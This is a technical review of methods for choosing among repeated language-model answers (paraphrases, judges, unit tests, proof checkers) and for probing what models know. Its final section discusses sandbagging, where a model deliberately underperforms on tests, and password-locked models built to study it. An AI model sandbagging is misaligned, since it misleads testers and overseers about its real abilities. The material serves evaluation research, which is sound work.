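Nogueira and colleagues combined scoring with voting. Each result gets 1 point for every rewording that ranks it first, 1/2 for every rewording that ranks it second, and so on. The selector multiplies this total by a small neural network's estimate of how likely the result is to be right. On a test of finding Wikipedia paragraphs, the combination scored 12.3 out of 100, more than the vote total alone (11.1) or the network's estimate alone (10.9).

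This selector improved BiDAF's answers to *Jeopardy!* clues but not those of BERT, a better answering system. On the test set, BERT scored 69.1 F1 both with the original wording and with the selector. A perfect selector, which always picks the best answer in the pool of rewordings, would have scored 75.4. The validation set showed the same pattern, with 71.2 for both the original wording and the actual selector, and 76.8 for a perfect one.

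Nogueira and colleagues suspect that the rewordings and answers don't contain enough information to tell good answers from bad ones. They tried giving the selector the text around each answer, but found no way of doing so that helped.

Their document-search results make this explanation more plausible. In that task the selector can read each document's text, and using BERT as the selector raised the score for finding the right Wikipedia page from 30.5 to 42.5. The rewordings hardly mattered once the selector was this good. A standard method that just adds related words to the query scored 13.5 on its own and 41.3 with BERT.

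Another possible explanation for the failure on quiz answers is that the small network was much weaker than BERT. It may have improved BiDAF's results by learning what *Jeopardy!* answers usually look like, which BERT had probably already learned from the same clues. The experiments with quiz answers did not test BERT as a selector, so they can't show whether the failure came from a lack of information or a weak selector. Either way, a selector that works with one system may be useless with a stronger one, even when better answers are available.

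A scorer can also do well in one subject and badly in another. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed published answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, along with scores from Weaver, which combines many imperfect scorers and judges. Returning the answer with the highest Weaver score gave 86% accuracy on MATH-500 with 4 answers to choose from and 93% with 64. On GPQA's science questions, the same rule gave only about 43%, while choosing with a single language-model judge gave 46% to 49%.

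### Language models as judges

A judge needs no training for the task. It reads the question and one answer, then accepts or rejects the answer. The agent returns one of the accepted answers at random. Iyengar had verdicts from eight such judges. On MATH-500, a judge picked at random accepted 93.1% of the correct answers, but also 50.7% of the wrong ones. Choosing among the accepted answers raised accuracy only from about 78% to about 81%.

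Consulting more judges seems an obvious remedy, but it works only if their errors differ. Let T₁ and F₁ be the shares of correct and wrong answers that one judge accepts, and let T_k and F_k be the shares that a majority of k judgements accepts. With many answers to choose from, the extra judgements make the returned answer less reliable if

F_k / F₁ > T_k / T₁,

that is, if they increase the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of correct ones.

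Over all the MATH-500 answers, going from one judgement to nine increased the acceptance of wrong answers more than that of correct ones, by a factor of 1.052 compared with 1.026. The effect was small, and the agent's accuracy changed by at most 0.3 points. Acceptance of wrong answers rose because many of them looked right to most of the judges. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges, and taking a majority makes such answers even more likely to pass.

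On GPQA, nine judgements reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the acceptance of correct answers by 7%. Accuracy rose by 1.2 points with 4 answers to choose from and by 4.8 points with 64. An agent would need a sample of questions with known answers to tell which of these two situations it was in.

Wang and colleagues report that varied prompts still help when GPT-4o-mini judges its own answers. However, they gave the judge an easier task than choosing one answer to return, so their results don't measure the accuracy of a single returned answer. In mathematics, they counted a problem as solved if any of the ten highest-scored answers was correct. In programming, GPT-4o-mini wrote ten tests per problem, and they counted a program as correct if it passed at least one of them.

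### Letting the system choose

An agent can also show the system its own earlier answers and ask which is best. Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2023) call this Ask-to-Choose in *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models*. They had an older OpenAI model paraphrase each TruthfulQA question in four ways: using synonyms, changing word forms, changing the sentence structure and changing conjunctions. The model under test answered all four paraphrases and shortened each answer to a word or two. It then picked one option from a numbered list of the short answers, plus "Don't know the correct answer".

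Asking the system to choose among its own answers needs only text, and a rare answer can win if the system recognises it as correct. Raj and colleagues report gains of up to 47% on their accuracy measures and consistency up to seven times as high. Those accuracy measures compare an answer's words or meaning with a reference answer, so the 47% is not the share of questions the models newly got right. Their method asks the model to choose again for each paraphrase, and the choices can differ, so an agent would still need a rule for picking the final answer.

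Whatever led the system to a wrong answer may also lead it to pick that answer from a list. More consistent choices are therefore not necessarily better, and Raj and colleagues found no correlation between consistency and accuracy across their models.

Their later method, which Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe in *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance*, uses similar steps to produce training data. It starts from questions with known answers and adds each known answer to the list of options, which makes sense for that purpose. Models trained on the results became more than twice as consistent. But an agent without an answer key can't add the correct answer to the list, so these results don't show how well such an agent would choose.

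### Agreement between paraphrases

Paraphrases can also help test a candidate answer, because a correct answer should stay the same when the question is reworded. In *Finding the Cracks*, Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a selector on this idea. Their method starts from one written solution and looks for a token at which the model would have continued differently given a paraphrase of the question. It tries ten tokens at that point, including the original, and has the model finish the solution from each one, once with the original question and once with each of three or four paraphrases.

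Each of the ten continuations gives a candidate answer. Its score is the number of paraphrases that lead to the same answer as the original question, and the highest-scoring candidate is chosen. If there is a tie, agreement counts for more when the paraphrase differs more from the original.

With Llama-3.1-8B, this method reached 50.0% accuracy on MATH-500. Accuracy was 48.2% when Shi and colleagues continued the solutions with only the original question and took a majority vote. Across five tests, the method beat majority voting by 0.8 to 2.4 points. Some of that advantage may come from better solutions, because the paraphrases changed how the model continued the solutions as well as how the method chose among the answers.

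The larger gain came from changing tokens. Ordinary self-consistency with 48 attempts reached only 37.8% on MATH-500, about 10 points less than changing tokens and then voting. An outside agent can't change tokens this way, because doing so requires the probabilities of individual tokens and a way to make the model continue from a partly written solution. The agent can still ask several paraphrases of the question and check whether an answer recurs, but that is close to an ordinary vote.

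Agreement is useful evidence that an answer is correct, though weaker than it may seem. On school arithmetic problems, more than 90% of solutions with correct answers matched the answer to at least one of five paraphrases, compared with around 30% of those with wrong answers. If half of the candidates are correct, an answer that passes this check has about a 75% chance of being correct. If only one in ten is correct and the rates stay the same, the chance falls to about 25% (0.09 out of 0.09 + 0.27). On hard questions, where the agent most needs help, most of the answers that pass would therefore still be wrong.

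### Tests and proof checkers

Software can check some answers without relying on human judgment. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules. If it also accepts every correct proof in the pool, selected accuracy (the share of problems where the chosen answer is correct) equals coverage (the share where the pool contains a correct answer). If it fails to process a correct proof, the agent only has to make more attempts. The main limitation is that someone has to state the problem in a formal language, and if they translate it badly, the checker can accept a proof of the wrong statement.

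Unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, cover much more practical work. Brown and colleagues used them on SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real problems in published software. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the problems in one attempt. When it made 250 attempts per problem, at least one passed the tests for 56% of them. The best system at the time fixed 43% with a single attempt. Five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% and cost $10.80 in total, while one attempt per problem with GPT-4o solved 24.0% and cost $39.

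In most of their experiments, coverage c after k attempts roughly followed the curve

c = exp(a × kᵇ),

where a and b are negative numbers fitted to the data. Over much of the range, each tenfold increase in attempts added a similar number of points. The curve rises slowly because problems differ so much in difficulty. Iyengar calculates that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves one of Brown and colleagues' MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would give a coverage of 96%. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

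The 56% on SWE-bench Lite is also a coverage figure, because the same tests selected the programs and graded them. A faulty program that passed counted as a success. Brown and colleagues checked the tests for errors and found that for 11.3% of the problems, the tests could give different results for the same program. They also checked 122 problems from CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems, and found that the tests for 35 of them rejected solutions known to be correct.

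*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) used HumanEval's original tests to select programs and the more thorough tests of HumanEval+ to find out how many of those programs were faulty. One faulty program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

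Programs that passed were more often faulty when a weaker model wrote them. For some weak models, even the programs that passed were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so no number of attempts could make those models match GPT-4o.

This is compatible with Iyengar's finding that only 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, pass the original tests, compared with 31% of those by GPT-4o. A strong model's wrong programs are harder to detect, but it writes far fewer of them. Suppose that Vicuna-7B writes a correct program 10% of the time and GPT-4o 90% of the time, and that every correct program passes. Then the share of passing programs that are correct is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.015), or 88%, for Vicuna-7B and 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.31), or 97%, for GPT-4o.

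### How false positives limit the gain

Suppose that each attempt at a question is correct with probability p, and that a check accepts a share τ of correct answers and a share f of wrong ones. An attempt is then both correct and accepted with probability a = τp, and accepted at all with probability s = a + f(1 − p). The agent makes N attempts and returns one accepted answer at random, or nothing if the check rejects them all. Iyengar proves that it returns a correct answer with probability

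S_N = (a / s) × [1 − (1 − s)ᴺ].

The part in square brackets is the chance that the check accepts at least one answer, which approaches 1 as N grows. The fraction a/s is the share of accepted answers that are correct. It doesn't depend on N, so it is a ceiling that more attempts can't raise.

Under this rule, extra attempts never make a correct result less likely on a single question. Problems arise when questions differ in difficulty. In an invented example, an agent faces 1,000 easy questions, which the system gets right half the time, and 1,000 hopeless ones, which it always gets wrong. The check accepts every correct answer and 5% of the wrong ones.

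| Attempts per question | Correct answers returned | Wrong answers returned | Correct minus wrong | Share of returned answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 75 | 425 | 87% |
| 4 | 904 | 231 | 673 | 80% |
| 10 | 952 | 449 | 503 | 68% |
| 80 | 952 | 1,031 | −79 | 48% |

After ten attempts, the agent has found nearly all the correct answers it will ever find. Further attempts mostly add chances for a wrong answer to pass on questions the agent will never get right. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best number of attempts is four.

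Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern with real programs. They drew 200 attempts per problem from each model, gave 1 point for returning a correct program, subtracted a penalty for returning a faulty one, and gave nothing if no program passed. With a penalty of 4 points, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models they plotted, which came from the Llama-3.1 and Code Llama families. With a high enough penalty, making no attempts was best. For some models, however, faulty programs became more common only slowly, so many more attempts were worthwhile when the penalty was low. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain this difference between models.

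The number of attempts needed to get an accepted answer is therefore a clue to whether the answer is right. In the invented example, an answer that passes on the first attempt is correct 87% of the time. If the first nine attempts fail and the tenth passes, the answer is correct only 2% of the time, because the question is almost certainly one of the hopeless ones. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports a similar trend in mathematical reasoning. Human experts re-checked answers that an automatic check had accepted after two to eight attempts, and the share they found wrong rose with the number of attempts. Language-model judges underestimated how many were wrong.

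Extra attempts can do more damage when the agent returns the answer with the highest score. Suppose that 60% of attempts are correct, 39% are wrong and get low scores, and 1% are wrong but score higher than any correct answer. Accuracy is 60% with one attempt and 90% with ten, but falls to 37% with 100 because the pool probably contains at least one of these misleading answers. Iyengar proves that, in general, accuracy approaches the share of correct answers among those with the top score as the number of attempts grows. Whether accuracy falls depends on the scorer. It levelled off with the reward model that Brown and colleagues tested on mathematics problems.

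A stricter check lets fewer wrong answers through, but it also rejects more correct ones, which does more harm when there are few attempts. Iyengar shows this with an AI agent that repairs software and a language model that estimates whether each repair works. With only one attempt per problem, accepting only repairs with an estimate of at least 0.5 lowered the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the agent had no replacements for the working repairs it rejected. A planning method that Iyengar fitted to problems with known outcomes used no filter for one attempt, a lenient filter for two and a stricter one for four or more.

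## What a correct answer found this way shows about the system

BERT, the language model that Google released in 2018, can fill in a blank in a sentence. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) asked it who makes DirectX, a component of Windows. Its first choice for "DirectX is developed by ___" was Intel, but for "DirectX is created by ___" it was Microsoft, which is correct.

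To conclude from a correct answer to a reworded question that BERT already had the fact, we must rule out that BERT hit on the answer by luck or that the new wording supplied it. Faghih and colleagues make the same inference about whole tests when they treat a correct answer to at least one paraphrase as evidence of "latent knowledge".

BERT gave Microsoft a probability of about 11% under both wordings, while Intel fell from about 35% to 10%, which left Microsoft narrowly in front. The paraphrase therefore helped by making the wrong answer less likely. The next candidates under the first wording were IBM, Google and Nokia, so BERT connected DirectX with Microsoft only as one of several large technology companies. An outside agent would have seen only "Intel" and then "Microsoft", so it would have needed further checks to find this out.

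### Luck

Suppose the system doesn't know the answer and each guess is right with probability g. If the guesses are independent, the chance that at least one of n guesses is right is

1 − (1 − g)ⁿ.

This is the chance baseline. It grows quickly when the system is choosing among only a few plausible answers:

| Plausible answers | 1 guess | 9 guesses | 100 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 99.8% | 100% |
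| 4 | 25% | 92% | 100% |
| 20 | 5% | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 10% |

On a test with four options, ten independent random guesses include the right answer 94% of the time. On an open question with twenty plausible answers, the chance is still 37% with nine guesses, one for the original wording and one for each of eight paraphrases.

Real guesses are rarely independent. A system that makes the same guess however the question is worded gains nothing from extra attempts. A system that never repeats a guess succeeds more often than the formula predicts, because nine different guesses among twenty answers include the right one 45% of the time. Asking for a new answer on each attempt therefore raises the baseline.

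The chance of guessing the answer to an open question depends on how many answers the system cannot rule out, and a little information about the subject can rule out most of them. If the system has to name the year in which a chemist won a prize and can identify only the decade, it has ten candidates left. Faghih and colleagues argue that luck hardly matters for open questions, because someone guessing the capital of France has thousands of cities to choose from, but their example assumes that the guesser knows only that the answer is a city.

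Their results suggest they are mostly right about SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. Qwen-3 1.7B in reasoning mode guessed freely, declining only 21% of the questions and getting 1.1% right. Of the questions it missed in the original wording, it answered 4.0% correctly on at least one paraphrase, so luck cannot have contributed more than that. GPT-4.1 did so for 20.4% of the questions it missed. Some of the difference may be because GPT-4.1 is better at narrowing down the candidates, which requires knowing the subject but not the answer.

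Luck is a bigger concern on TruthfulQA, where many questions have only two likely answers, a popular misconception and its denial. Qwen-3 0.6B answered 0.3% of SimpleQA questions correctly on at least one paraphrase. On TruthfulQA, it answered 20.4% correctly in the original wording and 43.1% on at least one paraphrase. The experiment's widest gap between these two measures was also on TruthfulQA.

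A tester who knows the baseline can correct for it. Suppose the system knows a share κ of the answers, gets all of those right at least once and guesses at the rest. With a chance baseline of B, coverage is C = κ + (1 − κ)B, and therefore

κ = (C − B) / (1 − B).

On multiple-choice tests, extra attempts make it harder to tell what the system knows. If ten attempts at a four-option test give a coverage of 96%, κ is only 29%, and an error of one point in coverage changes that estimate by about 18 points. With a single attempt, the same system would score about 47%, and an error of one point would change the estimate by only 1.3 points.

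The usual formula for estimating coverage from a larger set of answers, which programmers call the pass@k estimator, does not remove luck. It is unbiased, which means its estimates would average out to the true coverage for k attempts if someone repeated the experiment many times. A simpler estimate, 1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ, where c of the n answers are correct, is too low on average. With two correct answers out of ten and k = 3, it gives 0.49, while the pass@k estimator gives 0.53.

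The formula corrects only that error. It counts a lucky guess as a success and assumes the answer key is correct. If the attempts used different wordings, the result applies only to random draws from those wordings.

Reading the system's working can help show whether a correct answer was luck, which the final answer alone can't show. Brown and colleagues checked the reasoning behind 105 answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct that matched the reference answers to school arithmetic problems. The reasoning was sound in 96 cases and flawed in six. Even on problems that the model got right at most a tenth of the time, only one of 15 solutions had flawed reasoning, so most of these rare correct answers were not luck.

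The other three solutions were to a problem whose reference answer was wrong. The model had matched that wrong answer at least three times in 10,000 attempts, so the problem counted as solved in the coverage figure. The larger and stronger Llama-3-70B-Instruct never matched it. A tester could choose a few plausible wrong answers to each question in advance and count how often they turn up. If they turn up as often as the right answer, the coverage figure is weak evidence of knowledge.

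### Answering more often

A system can also get more answers right by declining fewer questions. This makes it harder to interpret a test in which Faghih and colleagues tried to turn their findings into a practical method. They told each model to write several paraphrases of a question, use them to understand what the user wanted, and then give one final answer or admit that it didn't know. Each model gave only one answer, so it had no extra guesses and needed no selector.

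Six of the seven models answered more SimpleQA questions correctly this way. Faghih and colleagues conclude that self-paraphrasing can partly recover latent knowledge. The last column below, calculated from their figures, shows the share of attempted questions that each model answered correctly.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% | 18.9% → 15.3% |
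| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% | 44.1% → 45.4% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 25.5% → 18.9% | 45.0% → 49.3% |
| Llama-3 8B | 4.0% → 5.8% | 39.2% → 54.0% | 9.3% → 9.7% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1.0% → 2.0% | 3.7% → 10.8% | 21.3% → 15.6% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.5% → 1.1% | 2.4% → 21.8% | 17.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 2.7% → 4.0% | 48.3% → 76.3% | 5.3% → 5.0% |

GPT-3.5 declined 51.3% of the questions before and 19.4% after. Its correct answers rose by 3.1 percentage points and its wrong answers by 28.7, so only about one in ten of the additional answers was right. Four of the other five models that improved also answered many more questions, and their accuracy on the questions they answered stayed about the same or fell.

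Getting one in ten right is probably still better than blind guessing, so GPT-3.5 may have had some information about questions it had declined to answer. But an instruction to answer every question might have produced the same gain without the paraphrases, and Faghih and colleagues do not report that comparison.

GPT-4.1 is the exception. It answered only 2.6 percentage points more of the questions, which at its earlier accuracy should have added about 1.1 points of correct answers, but its correct answers rose by 2.4 points. The 1.3-point difference is the best evidence in the table that paraphrasing recovered knowledge, though it is small and has no published margin of error. GPT-4o, by contrast, declined more questions and became more accurate on those it answered.

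### Help from the rewriter

Whoever rewords a question can add knowledge to it. The clearest case comes from Asawa and colleagues, whose small trained model writes advice for a larger black-box model.

The advisor was trained by reinforcement learning on the black-box model's scores, much as Google's 2017 agent learned to reword quiz clues. The black-box model never changed, so anything learned from the scores had to be in the advisor.

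In one task, GPT-5, the black-box model, wrote reviews for five users, each with a preference that the request did not mention. A trained advisor raised GPT-5's scores on this and two similar tasks from 40–60% to at least 85%. The advisor had learned the users' preferences from the scores and passed them on, so the better reviews are not evidence that GPT-5 already had this information.

A translation task is closer to ordinary question answering. The models translated Kalamang, a language with very little written material, into English, using translations of similar fragments. Asawa and colleagues measured how closely the output matched a reference translation; a human expert scored 51.6. GPT-4o mini scored 33.1 alone, 33.2 with an untrained advisor and 45.8 with a trained one. For GPT-5, a trained advisor raised the score only from 46.2 to 47.8. Asawa and colleagues suggest that the advice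 filled gaps in GPT-4o mini's knowledge that GPT-5 had mostly filled without it. The 12.7-point gain doesn't show that GPT-4o mini already knew more Kalamang than its unaided translations revealed.

The tax results are harder to interpret. GPT-5.2 received the complete filing instructions with every question, and the advisor commented on its first attempt. Even if the advice pointed out a missed step, GPT-5.2 still had to do the calculation. Its higher score is therefore evidence of what it can do with guidance, but doesn't show that it would have found the right answer on its own.

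The same problem affects rewordings and hints from a general-purpose model. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini solution ideas written by other models, it solved more problems if the writer was a stronger model. They also had GPT-4o-mini write its own ideas, which add no outside knowledge. On mathematics problems, it solved 73% within 100 attempts with the plain prompt, 76% with its own ideas and 79% with ideas from a group of four models that included itself. On the HumanEval programming problems, the figures were 90.9%, 93.3% and 95.1%. So at least half of the gain needed no outside knowledge. The rest may have come from what the other models knew or from the greater variety of their ideas.

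A selector can supply knowledge too. Suppose a system picks at random among four options, and the agent asks it ten times. The right option will be among the answers 94% of the time. If the selector can always recognize the right option, the agent as a whole will score 94%, even though the system has no knowledge of the subject.

### Recalling facts or learning to guess them

When a rewriter has learned from examples, the help it gives the system can be hard to notice, because its wording can improve the system's guesses without containing any particular answer. The best evidence of this comes from attempts to find out which facts BERT had stored.

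*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) introduced LAMA, a test that turns facts into sentences with a blank, such as "Dante was born in ___". An answer counts as correct if the model ranks the right word first. All facts of the same type, such as place of birth, use the same template. One part of LAMA covers 41 types of fact, with up to 1,000 examples of each. BERT got 31.1% of these right with hand-written templates.

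Jiang and colleagues searched for better templates. They took some from Wikipedia sentences that mention both halves of a fact, and made others by translating a template into German and back. They chose among them using a set of facts that did not overlap with the test. Using the best single template for each type of fact raised the score to 34.1%, and a weighted combination reached 39.6%. In 52.6% of cases, at least one of about 40 templates produced the right answer.

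Always giving the most common answer of each type would score 22.0%, because some answers are very frequent. Jiang and colleagues therefore also calculated accuracy separately for each possible answer and averaged the results, so that a frequent answer counts no more than a rare one. On this measure, always giving the most common answer scores 2.2%, compared with 22.8% for the hand-written templates and 38.0% when at least one of the 40 succeeds.

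This measure guards well against a single repeated guess, but less well against 40 different guesses. Each type of fact has about 151 possible answers on average. If each of 40 templates always produced a different one of them, whatever the question, the pool would score about 26% without any knowledge. Real templates are unlikely to be that extreme, but 2.2% is too low a baseline for judging the 38.0%.

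Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, tested whether better prompts recall facts or learn to guess them. In one example, BERT had to name a position that a person had held. With the hand-written template "[person] has the position of ___", it answered "bishop" 9.5% of the time. With a template from Jiang and colleagues that adds "a" before the blank, it answered "bishop" 50.9% of the time, although this was correct for only 27.3% of the people. Accuracy doubled from 8.0% to 16.1%.

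Zhong and colleagues first measured how much guessing could achieve without a language model. Always giving the most common answer in the training facts scored 17.3%. A simple program that also looked at the words in a name scored 24.6%, although none of the test facts were in its training set. It learned, for example, that organisations with "football" in their names tend to belong to FIFA and that Chevrolet makes the Chevrolet Impala.

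They then searched for prompts for a version of BERT with random parameters, which had never learned anything from text. Their search method, OptiPrompt, still scored about 20%. (It adjusts the numbers that represent the prompt instead of choosing words, which requires access to the model's gradients, so an outside agent couldn't use it.)

Finally, they divided the test into 10,546 facts that a program could predict from the training facts alone and 23,493 that their programs could not. AutoPrompt, in the table below, is an earlier method that uses gradients to search for useful words.

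| Prompts | Guessable facts | Other facts | All facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 41.5% | 24.3% | 31.1% |
| Best single template from Jiang and colleagues' search | 47.0% | 25.6% | 34.1% |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2% | 26.7% | 42.2% |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6% | 33.0% | 48.6% |

About five sixths of AutoPrompt's improvement over the hand-written prompts, weighted by the number of facts, comes from guessable facts. For OptiPrompt, the share is nearly two thirds. OptiPrompt's gain of 8.7 points on the other facts is better evidence of recall, though Zhong and colleagues point out that some of these facts may be predictable in ways their programs missed. BERT may also have stored many of the guessable facts.

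The split is especially useful for individual templates. Adding "a" to the template about positions raised accuracy from 11.2% to 28.5% on the guessable facts but left it at 5.1% on the others, so guessing could explain the whole improvement. For people's religions, a paraphrased template raised accuracy from 0.0% to 80.7% on the guessable facts and from 1.4% to 35.6% on the others, and the second increase is much harder to explain without recall.

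Some of the gains have a simpler cause. The hand-written template for citizenship, "[person] is ___ citizen", scored 0.0% because the blank calls for an adjective and the test accepts only country names. For the Norwegian Jens Evensen, BERT filled the blank with "Danish". The template "[person] is a citizen of ___", which calls for a country name, scored 41.5%, so the original score was misleadingly low.

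Even real recall may not be the ability a tester wanted to measure. *Identity or Evidence?* (2026) examined a life-science benchmark in which models predict which programmes advanced. On the questions where recall gave a definite answer, predictions made without any of the supporting evidence were right 84.9% of the time. When models were told to recall the recorded outcome instead, they were right 83.6% of the time, and the two sets of answers agreed in 93.7% of cases. A correct answer on this benchmark may show only that the model remembered the outcome, not that it could have predicted it.

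### Controls that separate the explanations

Each of these explanations predicts something different, so a tester can check them separately:

| Control | What it helps to detect |
|---|---|
| Count how often plausible wrong answers appear in the pool | Luck |
| Ask the question again in new wordings | Luck |
| Require an answer to every question, before and after rewording | A gain from declining less often |
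| Use the same wording with a different subject | A wording that suggests one answer to everything |
| Send the rewordings to a system that lacks the knowledge | An answer contained in the wording |
| Have the tested system write its own rewordings | Knowledge from another model |
| Fix the rewordings before anyone sees the test answers | Knowledge from the answer key |

A tester can check a surprising correct answer with little effort by asking the question in new wordings. A system that guesses evenly and independently among twenty answers has only about a 0.1% chance of getting at least three of five new paraphrases right. The original answer doesn't count toward the five, because the tester picked it for being correct.

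A wording can succeed repeatedly just because it always pushes the system towards the same answer. One AutoPrompt template for positions places the words "explorers voting municipal" and "consecrated" between the person's name and the blank, and BERT answers "bishop" for every person in the test. The template would seem to work perfectly if tried only on bishops, but trying it on anyone else would reveal the problem.

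The search for rewordings also needs questions separate from those in the test. *Inside-Out* (2025) followed the same principle when training a program to recognise correct answers from a model's internal values, using 2,000 questions filtered so that no facts overlapped with the test. Separate facts prevent direct copying, but Zhong and colleagues' results show that a search can still learn which answers are common. Checking for this requires a comparison with a model that has learned only from the search questions.

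### What failed attempts show

A correct answer shows that at least one wording of the question works. Once the tester has accounted for luck and any help given to the system, the share of questions with a correct answer is therefore a lower bound on the share the system can answer. Failures don't give a comparable upper bound, because an untried wording might still work.

The templates for religion show how wrong such a bound could be. BERT got 0.6% right with the hand-written template and 59.8% with a paraphrase, so someone who had tried only the first might have concluded that it knew almost nothing about people's religions. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) used varied prompts for each fact and likewise found more knowledge than the best single template revealed. It also found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, made models worse at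 recalling facts, so a wrong answer may come from this later training rather than a gap in what the model learned earlier.

Faghih and colleagues say that any-correct accuracy approximates an upper bound on latent knowledge. The estimate could be too high because some correct answers are lucky guesses, or too low because untried wordings might have produced more correct answers. The researchers acknowledge that their paraphrases cover only part of the variety in real questions.

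Failures do support a narrower, statistical conclusion. Suppose a tester draws n wordings at random from a large collection, sends each one once and gets only wrong answers. Let p be the average chance that a wording from the collection succeeds. The probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit for p at 95% confidence is the value at which this probability equals 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

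If p were above the limit, an unbroken run of failures this long would happen less than 5% of the time. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. The limit is about 3% after 100 failures and about 0.03% after 10,000.

In an extreme example from Brown and colleagues, eight Pythia models solved none of the CodeContests programming problems they were given, even with 10,000 attempts at each. This puts an upper limit of 0.03% on the chance that any one model solves any one problem in a single attempt. Brown and colleagues suspect that these models saw too little programming in training. Their result is strong evidence that success is rare with the prompt they used, but another prompt could have a higher success rate.

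The same restriction applies to a collection of rewordings, because p is an average over the wordings the reformulator might produce. If the reformulator only writes polite, complete sentences, repeated failures don't show whether a string of keywords would work. Sampling can also miss an effective wording that the reformulator rarely produces. If one wording in 1,000 always succeeds and the others never do, 100 random draws will miss it about 90% of the time.

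A low limit can still allow many successes when a system has many users. If p is 0.03%, a million queries would produce about 300 successes. This matters most for dangerous abilities, where a few successes may be enough to cause harm.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes how to learn more from a limited number of queries. It uses each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the query brings out the behaviour, and bases its forecast on the highest of these probabilities. Queries that come close to working are therefore informative even if they never succeed during the test.

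Suppose the best of 10 queries has a 0.01% chance of bringing out a behaviour, the best of 100 has a 0.1% chance and the best of 1,000 has a 1% chance. If the trend continues, the best of 10,000 will bring it out 10% of the time, and the best of 100,000 nearly every time. A tester who sent each of the first 1,000 queries once would have about a 93% chance of never seeing the behaviour, if the chances of the less effective queries follow the same pattern.

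Unless the system reports the probabilities of its tokens, an agent would have to repeat a query thousands of times to estimate such small probabilities. The forecast assumes that the trend continues and that later queries resemble the ones in the sample, so it doesn't account for a completely different kind of wording. Neither the forecast nor the 3/n rule can show what a system can do if it is failing on purpose.

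## Systems that hold back, and what access to the internals adds

BERT gave Intel as the developer of DirectX, but changing one verb in the prompt corrected the mistake. Rewording suits accidental failures like this because they depend on the wording, so each new version is another chance to get the right answer.

A system may sandbag, meaning deliberately underperform on a test, when it recognises a dangerous topic or recognises that it is being tested. Rewording the question may not help, because a paraphrase keeps the topic by definition. If the system recognises the topic in 99.9% of wordings and answers badly whenever it does, ten rewordings have at most a 1% chance of producing a good answer, however capable the system is.

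Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, mention several possible causes of sandbagging. An AI system may be pursuing a goal of its own, its developers may have trained it to fool testers, or its training may have gone wrong, for example when an attempt to remove a dangerous ability only suppressed it. In each case, a tester who relies on the system's answers will underestimate its abilities.

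### Levels of access

A tester who suspects sandbagging can ask the developer for more access. These are the main levels, roughly from least to most:

| Access | What a tester can do with it |
|---|---|
| Text in and out | Send any question and read the reply, sometimes with the system's written reasoning |
| Answer probabilities | See how close the system came to giving another answer, and measure small changes with fewer queries |
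| Starting the reply | Write the first words of the reply and let the system continue |
| Fine-tuning | Train the system further on correct examples, then test it again |
| Full internals | Read and change the activations and parameters, and use gradients to search for revealing inputs |

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) use "black-box access" for the first level, "grey-box access" for partial information such as probabilities, and "white-box access" for the last two levels. Writing the start of the system's reply is harder to classify, because it involves only text but an ordinary chat window doesn't allow it.

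The order is only approximate. A developer can let outsiders fine-tune a model through an interface without showing them its parameters, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.5. Charnock and colleagues point out that even probabilities can be sensitive, because outsiders can use them to work out details such as the model's size.

Safeguards on the public version of a system can hide what the underlying model can do, so testers get a better idea of its limits from a version that doesn't refuse requests. Charnock and colleagues add that the model's written reasoning can help a tester distinguish a real lack of ability from a refusal or apparent underperformance.

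### Models with a password

To test whether a method uncovers hidden abilities, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they can measure. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models by training them to answer like a strong model if the prompt contained a password and like a much weaker one if it didn't, so a tester without the password sees only the weak answers.

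They then tried to recover the strong answers by fine-tuning without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as programming, one correct example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions from MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains less information and is easier to memorise. Training on one subject often unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password.

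The quality of the examples mattered. When the examples came from an older and weaker model, the locked models outperformed that model but often stayed far below their full performance. This is a problem for testing very capable systems, because people may not be able to write examples as good as the system's best work.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which does not need good examples. It recovered most of the programming ability but did worse on competition mathematics, where the locked model's answers were so poor that there was little to reward. AQA's reformulator had to learn paraphrasing first for the same reason.

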